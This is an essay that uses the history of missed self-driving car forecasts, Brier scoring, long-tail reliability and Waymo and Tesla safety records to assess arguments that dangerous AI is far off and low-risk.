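# Self-driving car forecasts and what they teach about estimates of AI risk

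## How late driverless cars became an argument about AI risk

Driverless cars steer, brake and navigate by computer, with no person ready to take over. In the 2010s several companies announced dates by which the public would be riding in them, and missed most of those dates. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, now run in a number of cities, but they arrived years later than promised and operate only within set areas. Over the same period, a separate debate grew about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who doubt that danger often cite driverless cars. They argue that if engineers needed so long to turn a convincing demonstration into a dependable taxi, an AI able to threaten humanity must be a long way off, and the risk must be small.

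In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that slow progress on driverless cars meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was also far off. He began with an estimate from Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving car project, that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic over the next "30 to 50 years". Brooks reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive, and he considered driving a very low bar for such intelligence. Whatever delays driverless cars for decades must therefore delay AGI for at least as long. He also took the delay as a reason to doubt that AI would threaten humanity's existence any time soon.

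### Scoring a forecast

A missed date reflects worse on a forecaster who was confident than on one who was unsure. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked this for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain below 20%, but only half the time when the forecaster had put it at 80% or more. The forecaster had some ability to predict rain but was far too confident.

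Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a robotaxi service will open in a certain city by the end of the year. If it opens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it gives double these numbers and runs from 0 to 2.)

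Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. But nobody can score an executive who names a date without a probability, which makes the record of self-driving car forecasts harder to judge.

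Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In 2022 a group of them gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). It happened in July 2025. Their Brier score on that question was about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Neither one question nor one missed date can establish that a group is badly calibrated.

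A rain forecaster can fall back on how often it has rained in the past, but it is much less clear which past cases an AI forecaster should use. The set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the current one is called a reference class, and choosing it can determine the forecast before any other evidence is considered. Driverless cars suggest long delays. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on precedents such as electricity and the personal computer, which also suggest long delays; electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. Recent AI milestones suggest faster progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the heads of AI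 companies were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little.

### Why the last stretch takes so long

Most driving is routine, and a system that handles routine driving can look finished. Most of a capable system's remaining failures come from the many rare situations known as the long tail. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating traffic from dashcam video, lists debris and animals, washed-out lane markings, vehicles on the wrong side of the road, and glare. Such cases are costly to collect because each extra hour a fleet drives mostly adds more routine driving.

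Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has estimated how rare unusual driving situations are. For the dataset in *WOD-E2E* (2025), an automated search of its driving records found 6,888 miles that might contain them, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly three in ten of those miles, leaving 0.03%. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats this rarity, together with the enormous number of ways a traffic scene can vary, as the root cause of the safety problem, and compares it to diagnosing an uncommon disease. Engineers must drive ten million miles to see a once-in-a-million-miles fault ten times, and after they fix it, the next fault is rarer still. They measure progress in nines of reliability, and each added nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means ten times fewer failures.

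Last-mile friction is all the work and delay between a system that usually succeeds and one that people can rely on and deploy widely. The long tail accounts for part of it, and permits, insurance and public trust account for some of the rest. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who worked on driving software at Tesla, described a "demo-to-product gap" in remarks quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. He thought the gap was especially wide for driving because failures there have such serious consequences, which he said may not be true of many other jobs.

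One way to cope with the long tail is to restrict where and when the car drives. The standard vocabulary for this comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out six levels:

- Level 0: the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed, and the human does the rest.
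- Level 2: the system handles both, and the human watches the road throughout.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a human must take over on request.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.
- Level 5: the same, wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could drive.

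Level 4 includes a wide range of systems. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades. A robotaxi in city traffic also meets it. So whether driverless cars have arrived depends on the level and the conditions. Brooks read Urmson's estimate as being about Level 5.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the reasoning from cars to AI risk looks like this:

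1. Driverless cars missed their dates.
2. They missed them because the last stretch, of reliability and deployment, takes longest.
3. An AI able to do catastrophic harm must cross a similar stretch.
4. So such an AI is far off, and the risk is low.

To check whether the cars were late, we need forecasts that people wrote down in advance, with a date, a definition of success and ideally a probability. A collection of famous promises is not enough, because people remember the boldest ones most easily. If independent engineers and forecasters gave the same dates low odds at the time, the missed dates are evidence of salesmanship by executives more than of a general failure to foresee how hard the problem was.

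The cause of the delay is also disputed. In a forum discussion titled *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, one participant said that residents of San Francisco, Phoenix, Wuhan and several other cities already could, and that politics and regulation, rather than technology, blocked a wider rollout. Comparing records of failures per mile with permit dates would help to decide between these explanations. A company that held a permit but kept its safety drivers was presumably waiting for its cars to become more reliable. If a company's cars had a better record than human drivers for years while officials refused permission, the delay would provide little evidence about AI. Technical and regulatory causes can also overlap, because safety requirements can slow the technology's improvement. *AI as Normal Technology* compares driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games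 by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a dangerous AI faces a similar delay. Brooks defended this inference by arguing that AGI includes driving, so it cannot arrive before driving does. That is sound if AGI means every human ability, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without having every ability, and machines do not acquire abilities in the order a person would expect. Williams notes that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Robotaxis were still limited to their service areas at the time. Roboticists call this pattern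 Moravec's paradox. Perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while abstract reasoning is often the reverse.

The better test is whether AI systems that act only through computers also show a gap between demonstrations and dependable work, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Even a gap this large causes a long delay only if progress is slow. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and Williams cites a doubling time of three to four months for task lengths on benchmarks since 2024. At that pace, real work would catch up with today's extrapolations in under two years. Naam's data suggest that progress in real work was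 slower, at least from June to October 2026, and the length of the delay depends heavily on how much slower. The comparison with driverless cars also depends on how often an AI could fail and still do great harm, since a taxi company can tolerate almost no failures.

Even if AI faces a similar stretch, the end of it may not be far away. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues for patience because some problems, including driverless cars and AGI, reveal their full difficulty only gradually, so people working on them underestimate what remains. The record of forecasts about AI itself is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI solved one in September 2026. That November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I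 was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. They may be wrong, as the car executives were, but the forecast that such AI is far off is now disputed, and the history of driverless cars is not enough on its own to support it.

### Later, slower to spread, or less dangerous

The argument concludes that dangerous AI is far off and that the risk is low, and it usually includes a third claim, that AI will spread slowly once it exists. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, evidence that AI will come later may not show that it is less likely ever to cause a catastrophe.

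Brooks's essay had already mixed the question of when driverless cars would first work with the question of how fast they would spread. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phasing-in over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, the 30 to 50 years describe how slowly a working technology spreads and are a poor guide to when it first works. Brooks disagreed, insisting that Urmson meant Level 5 and that the early deployments would fall short of it. *AI as Normal Technology* offers clearer terms. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows. It forecasts that economic and social impact will take decades, even if progress in methods speeds up enormously.

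Slow diffusion lowers the danger only if risks, like benefits, come mainly from deploying AI rather than from developing it, as the essay claims. In that case, a slow rollout gives institutions time to notice trouble and respond. But if a few copies of a system could do the damage from inside the company that built it, the pace at which hospitals and law firms adopt AI matters little. The premise about deployment is easy to overlook. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reported that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, thinks fears of AI running amok are overblown because AI is a normal technology, as if no further premise were needed.

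Delay alone need not lower the chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe. Suppose AGI is certain to come, and carries a 10% chance of prompt catastrophe whenever it comes. Moving its arrival from 2030 to 2050 cuts the chance of catastrophe before 2040 from 10% to zero, but the chance of one ever happening is still 10%. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, makes the related point that their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not about its direction. Brooks wrote that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible yet about the threats it might pose, which is not quite a claim that the eventual risk is low.

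A delay in powerful AI makes catastrophe less likely to ever happen only if people use the extra time to make the technology safer. The record of driverless cars is somewhat encouraging. *Dash2Sim* compiles publicly documented failures of commercial driverless vehicles between 2022 and 2026, some of which led to halted operations or, after deaths, to regulatory action. These failures were small enough for companies and regulators to survive and learn from. Anyone who takes reassurance from cars has to assume that the early failures of powerful AI would be too.

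## What car and technology executives promised

The best-known collection of driverless-car promises is a table that Rodney Brooks reprints in his yearly reviews of technology forecasts. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counted eighteen of its twenty forecasts as due by the end of 2025, and none of them as met. He had copied them in March 2017 from a website that tracked such statements. That site's page, Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, gives the speaker, date and original source for 26 forecasts, a few of which are missing from Brooks's table. These are typical:

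| Made | Speaker | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Andy Palmer, Nissan | Consumers can buy a fully autonomous car that handles city traffic by 2020 | Not met |
| 2014 | Stefan Moser, Audi | The next A8 limousine, due in 2017, drives itself with full autonomy | Audi offered Level 3 technology, which European regulators had still not approved in 2019 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A fully autonomous Tesla is ready by 2018, with approval one to three years later | First rides with no Tesla employee aboard in January 2026 |
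| 2016 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | Large numbers of self-driving cars are on the road by 2019 | Not met |
| 2016 | nuTonomy, a start-up | Commercial robotaxis run in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020 | Not met |
| 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Fleets use cars with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Ford narrowed the plan in 2019 |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) listed 21 forecasts, 12 of which had expired. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) listed 23, 17 of which had expired. Brooks did not mark any forecast as met in any edition.

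That result depends partly on a strict definition of a self-driving car. Brooks argues that when executives made these forecasts, the term meant a car with no driver aboard and no remote human input, and most people pictured a family car. Today it usually means a taxi service whose cars can ask for remote assistance, and Brooks does not accept that as what the companies promised. A more lenient judge would count a few of the vaguer forecasts as correct. In October 2017, for example, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia predicted that the industry would have "fully autonomous cars on the road" within four years. Three years later, Waymo opened a service to the public in a Phoenix suburb, with empty driver's seats and remote overseers. Nissan's and nuTonomy's forecasts would still count as wrong, because they promised particular products by particular dates.

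Ford scaled back its promise in stages. Early in 2015 Fields expected fully autonomous cars on the market within five years, but would not claim that Ford would make one. In August 2016 he committed Ford to 2021, for taxi-style fleets only, with sales to the public several years later. By 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, had admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". According to Autocar Professional, Ford's self-driving partner then said the 2021 car would have a capped top speed and work only in one part of a city. Ford missed the 2021 date even for this limited version. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* lists Ford's robotaxis among the failed predictions, along with a 2016 claim by Lyft's president that most of the company's rides would be in autonomous cars.

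### Google's early dates

Checking a forecast's original source can change whether the forecast seems right. In September 2012 California's governor visited Google to sign a law allowing tests of driverless cars with a person at the wheel. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, planned for employees to try the cars within a year and the public "several years after that", the Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He added that people could "count on one hand" the years before they experienced it, but he also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Driverless Future recorded all this as a plan to have cars on the market no later than 2018. Brin was wrong by that date, but his prediction of a decade was arguably right, because the cars were commercially available in one Phoenix suburb by then.

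Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, expected commercialisation to begin between 2017 and 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015). Later that year, he told a reporter that people might be able to buy such a car in about four years. Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying of his 12-year-old son, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." A goal is a weaker statement than a forecast, and a manager can reasonably set one that the team will probably miss.

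Fortune also reported that most car executives had estimated that a commercial driverless car was at least a decade away. That seems to conflict with the Driverless Future list, in which Nissan and Ford had already named 2020. Perhaps the list over-represents bold forecasts and so makes the industry look more confident than it was.

### Tesla's million robotaxis

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made more than thirty dated forecasts about self-driving since 2013, often stating how confident he was. In October 2014 he thought people would be able to sleep through a car journey in five or six years, and that regulators would need another two or three years to approve it. Eleven months later he moved his forecast for the technology up to 2018. From 2016 Tesla sold an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" while instructing drivers to keep their hands on the wheel (Deccan Chronicle,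 2019).

Musk's most famous forecast came in April 2019, at an event for investors. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reported his claim that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". He expected the cars to be good enough to satisfy Tesla by the second quarter of 2020, and regulators to then approve them in some places. Most would be customers' own cars, which a software update would turn into taxis. Tesla estimated that each could earn a gross profit of $30,000 a year. Asked about some of the figures behind this business case, Musk replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

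Journalists disagreed on what Musk had promised. Fortune (2019) reported that he had promised a million cars with the technology ready by mid-2020, which is a weaker claim than a million taxis in service. Musk had also said the software would soon be "feature complete". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) warned that software engineers use this phrase when every planned function is in place, even if the product is unfinished. A car that attempts every manoeuvre but regularly gets some wrong is therefore feature complete. Brooks proposed counting only Tesla taxis that had no safety driver and took paying members of the public along ordinary streets to destinations of their choice. He correctly predicted that there would be none at the end of 2020.

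Musk later promised the basic functions of Level 5 for 2020, better-than-human reliability for 2021 and full autonomy for 2023. In September 2024 a judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over his statements about self-driving, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

Tesla eventually opened a service. In April 2025 Musk promised paid rides in fully autonomous cars in Austin that June, beginning with 10 to 20 vehicles, as Mathews (2025) reported. The service opened on 22 June with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. Musk's expansion targets were less accurate. In July he hoped to reach about half the US population by the end of the year. In October he promised 500 cars in Austin by then, but by November he spoke of doubling the fleet, which Brooks took to mean about 60 cars. Musk had also named six more cities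 for 2025. Tesla did not open a driverless service in any of them that year, though it ran cars with safety drivers around San Francisco.

Progress was faster in 2026. Tesla took the monitors out of some Austin cars in January, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that mileage without a monitor rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. By early December Tesla was offering rides without monitors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco cars still had safety drivers. In January Brooks had written that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, a judgment that now looks too harsh.

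Six years after the deadline, Tesla's robotaxi fleet is still far smaller than promised in 2019. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a tracker that counted just over 1,300 vehicles at the start of December, about 0.13% of the promised million. Tesla now plans to start adding customers' cars in 2027, later than it first said. Its 10 million miles may include supervised driving, and Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

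Tesla still announces more than it delivers. In October 2026 it enlarged its Houston territory with only 34 cars to cover it, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. That same week, Musk declared victory over Waymo because Tesla had driven more miles in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally. Musk had forecast that Tesla's service would reach dozens of major cities by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left it covered eight areas.

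### Promises without probabilities

Almost none of the speakers gave a probability, so eighteen misses out of eighteen don't prove that their calibration was terrible. The same record would give an average Brier score of a respectable 0.09 if each speaker had privately put the chance of meeting the date at 30%, but a dreadful 0.81 if each had put it at 90%.

The eighteen missed forecasts were far from independent. They concerned one technology over roughly the same years, and every company faced the same long tail of rare situations. If the forecasts had been independent and each had a 30% chance of coming true, all eighteen would miss only about once in 600 tries. But if one underestimated problem caused all the misses, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to eighteen.

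Incentives also make the record harder to interpret, because a company can gain from naming an early date. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis*, quotes a *New York Times* report that companies long avoided mentioning remote assistance because "the illusion of complete autonomy" attracted attention and venture capital. Brooks thinks Musk's forecasts inflated Tesla's share price, though Fortune reported that the shares fell 3.9% on the day of the million-robotaxi promise. Musk also has a personal stake, since the pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis. This kind of salesmanship is not new. According to a history that Brooks cites, General Motors promised at the 1939 World's Fair that driverless cars would arrive by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair.

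Three forecasts on the Driverless Future list came from outside the companies, which allows a rough check on whether people with something to sell gave earlier dates. The president of an insurance industry institute expected truly autonomous cars to populate US roads between 2028 and 2032, and a panel of engineers thought they might make up as much as 75% of vehicles by 2040. The US transportation secretary, however, expected them to be in use all over the world by 2025. The two later dates are consistent with sellers giving earlier ones, but the sample is tiny and the forecasts describe different things.

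People in the field may also have expected slower progress than companies announced. In a review of the decade quoted in Mind Matters' *Expert*, the robotics entrepreneur Matthew Johnson-Roberson said technologists had understood that the hard problems would take 10, 15 or 20 years, despite the hype. He said this after the deadlines had begun to pass, so he may have remembered more caution than there was.

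Musk's record is the strongest evidence of real overconfidence, because he repeated the forecast for a decade and used phrases such as "for sure". If that phrase means 95%, one miss gets a Brier score of about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. Even so, outsiders cannot tell whether he believed his dates or used them to motivate staff and investors. Either way, his record is a reason to discount any new date he gives.

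In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home by the date Musk had given, and the Austin service opened in the promised month. He missed the targets that required hundreds of cars, several new cities or no one in the front seat. He has also missed deadlines for demonstrations, including a drive from Los Angeles to New York promised for 2017. A demonstration has to work only once, on a route and day the company chooses, so its success is poor evidence of when a dependable service will be ready.

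Brooks suggested that reporters ask of any "driverless" announcement whether an employee in the car can stop it, whether someone monitors it remotely and how many cars that person watches, whether another vehicle follows behind, and which streets, hours and weather are off limits. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, the cars carried employees who could stop them, so the service fell short of what had been promised. Tesla removed the employees from some cars seven months later and apparently from the whole fleet by August 2026. Those dates are better markers of when its driverless service arrived there than the launch date is.

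## Waymo: from a faultless test ride to a service in fourteen cities

Waymo has come closer than any other US company to a dependable driverless service, but its service came decades after the first demonstrations. Karpathy, in the interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, mentions a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself on roads in 1986. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns ran a computer-driven van on a motorway near Munich. In 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held its Urban Challenge, in which driverless cars had to follow traffic rules through a mock town. Google began test-driving its own cars in 2009, and by 2012 they were smooth enough for Brin to plan rides for employees. Around 2014 a friend at the project took Karpathy on a drive around Palo Alto. He remembers the drive as perfect, and he thought at the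 time that the finished product was very close.

Waymo took about six more years to open a service without safety drivers in one Phoenix suburb, and the service grew slowly at first. The company did not pass a million driverless miles until January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) counted 7.14 million by the end of that October. The June 2026 edition of Waymo's *From the road* put the total at more than 220 million by the end of March. Three months later it was 271.3 million, an increase of about a million miles every two days.

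At the end of 2025 Waymo served five cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to fourteen, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) gives thirteen metropolitan areas but lists fourteen cities, and notes that San José would make fifteen. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, while the newest cities had only dozens each. The September launches in San Diego and Tampa were limited to riders admitted gradually from a sign-up list, and the service opened to everyone there in mid-October, according to the October edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

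### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine. Going from 90% to 99% means removing nine failures from every hundred attempts, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% means removing nine from every ten thousand. Karpathy claims that both steps take about the same amount of work. A passenger would notice only the first. He estimates that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, and he thinks some kinds of software have to go through the same process.

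How many nines a car needs depends on how good people are, and people are very good. Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents*, started from the US road death rate of about one per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, then:

100 million miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10 billion decisions per death

One fatal error in ten billion decisions is a reliability of ten nines, or 99.99999999%. Vance compared this with the machine-learning systems of the time. The best programs read handwritten digits correctly about 99.9% of the time, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reached about 99.997% in a project on preventing rare failures in generated text. Human drivers were more reliable than Redwood's system by around five orders of magnitude.

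The figure of a hundred decisions is a guess, though guessing ten instead would remove only one nine. A more important caveat is that ten nines is the standard for fatal mistakes alone. People make mistakes far more often than once in ten billion decisions, but most of them kill nobody, because another driver brakes or the car ends up on an empty verge.

A perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability. If Karpathy's drive was ten miles long, it contained about a thousand decisions. A thousand successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of three in a thousand. The ride was therefore evidence for a reliability of 99.7%, or between two and three nines, while the job needs ten nines.

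At two or three nines every five years, going from one nine to ten would take 15 to 22 years. This is a rough guide at best. Karpathy did not specify whether he meant nines of reliability per drive, per mile or per decision. Waymo, which had more sensors than Tesla and closely mapped streets, opened its first public service eleven years after Google began testing.

Waymo has to become more reliable as it grows. Vincent Vanhoucke, one of its engineers, has pointed out that every week or month, a fleet encounters the kind of event that a driver encounters once in a lifetime. If Waymo drives ten times as far at the same reliability, it has ten times as many failures. To keep the number of incidents constant, it has to add a nine to its reliability, for example by going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

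### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Reliability this high is also hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate it. They treated each mile as a trial. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the chance of getting through n miles in a row is Rⁿ. A fleet with n clean miles behind it can then claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for n gives:

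n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes R equal to 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, n comes to 275 million miles without a single death. Measuring the death rate, or showing that it beats the human one, takes much longer. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles:

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
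|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no worse than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower, if it is truly 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest distance RAND calculated for establishing a death rate, and about 500 years to cover the longest. Google had 55 cars when the report came out, and its fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish its cars' death rate by test-driving them before letting the public use them.

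Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, nearly the lowest mileage RAND gave for comparing death rates. At the 2013 human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

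The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They had about 183 such crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from Waymo's human benchmark. About 3 crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with an expected 58. Chance does not explain gaps this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark.

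Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police records in the places where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. RAND's national figure was only 0.77 injuries per million miles. The units differ, since RAND counted injured people and Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes, but Waymo would look only slightly better than human drivers if compared with a national average. The company argues that local comparisons are fairer because crash rates vary so much from place to place. That seems right, because a taxi in central San Francisco meets more hazards per mile than a car on a rural interstate. But the 82% reduction therefore applies to city streets in Waymo's areas,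 not to driving in general.

Waymo finds 82% fewer airbag deployments without making any allowance for unreported crashes, so such an allowance does not explain the result. Airbags also go off in empty cars, so the result does not depend on empty robotaxis having fewer people to hurt.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) added that Waymo did worse than people in Austin. The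 study's data stop early in Waymo's time there, and Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may not show how safe its current cars are. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and nearly a fifth of the total does date from April to June 2026. Reimer also thinks that being safer than human drivers will not be enough to satisfy the public, and that a service on this scale will have to be "magnitudes safer".

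### What still goes wrong

Waymo's cars still need help from people. When the software is unsure, for example about which lane to take, the car can send a request to a remote assistance centre, where someone looks at the camera images and answers a question or draws a path. The car can reject the suggestion. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its staff do not drive cars remotely, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, but they have done so only in training. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). A company official told a Senate hearing that month that some of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*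 (2026).

California's regulator publishes how often the cars stop for this help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Measured per mile, Waymo has therefore achieved six nines if a failure means an injury crash, but only two if it means stopping for advice.

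Other helpers work at the roadside. According to Brooks, Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with more serious problems.

The California stops average about 1,760 a day, a light load for dozens of agents if requests arrive at random. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but also to request confirmation from a person in some cases. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Stationary cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service and had the fleet pull over. Waymo later changed the software to give the cars information about power cuts and make them act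 more decisively. Brooks suspects that Waymo had too few people on duty.

Reliability figures from ordinary days do not cover this kind of failure, because they don't show how many cars will get stuck at once. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but a thousand cars running the same program in the same city can all hit the same difficulty within an hour. By July 2026, after further trouble in San Francisco, federal standards had been proposed to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

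Freeways have been harder still. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it halted freeway rides nationwide because its cars had been entering construction zones. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

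School buses have been a similar problem. Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped buses, but reports of the same behaviour continued. Federal regulators are investigating whether the fix worked, in an inquiry covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A software fix can reach every car within days, but a company cannot be sure that the fix works in a rare situation until that situation has come up many more times.

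### Technology, regulation, cost and caution

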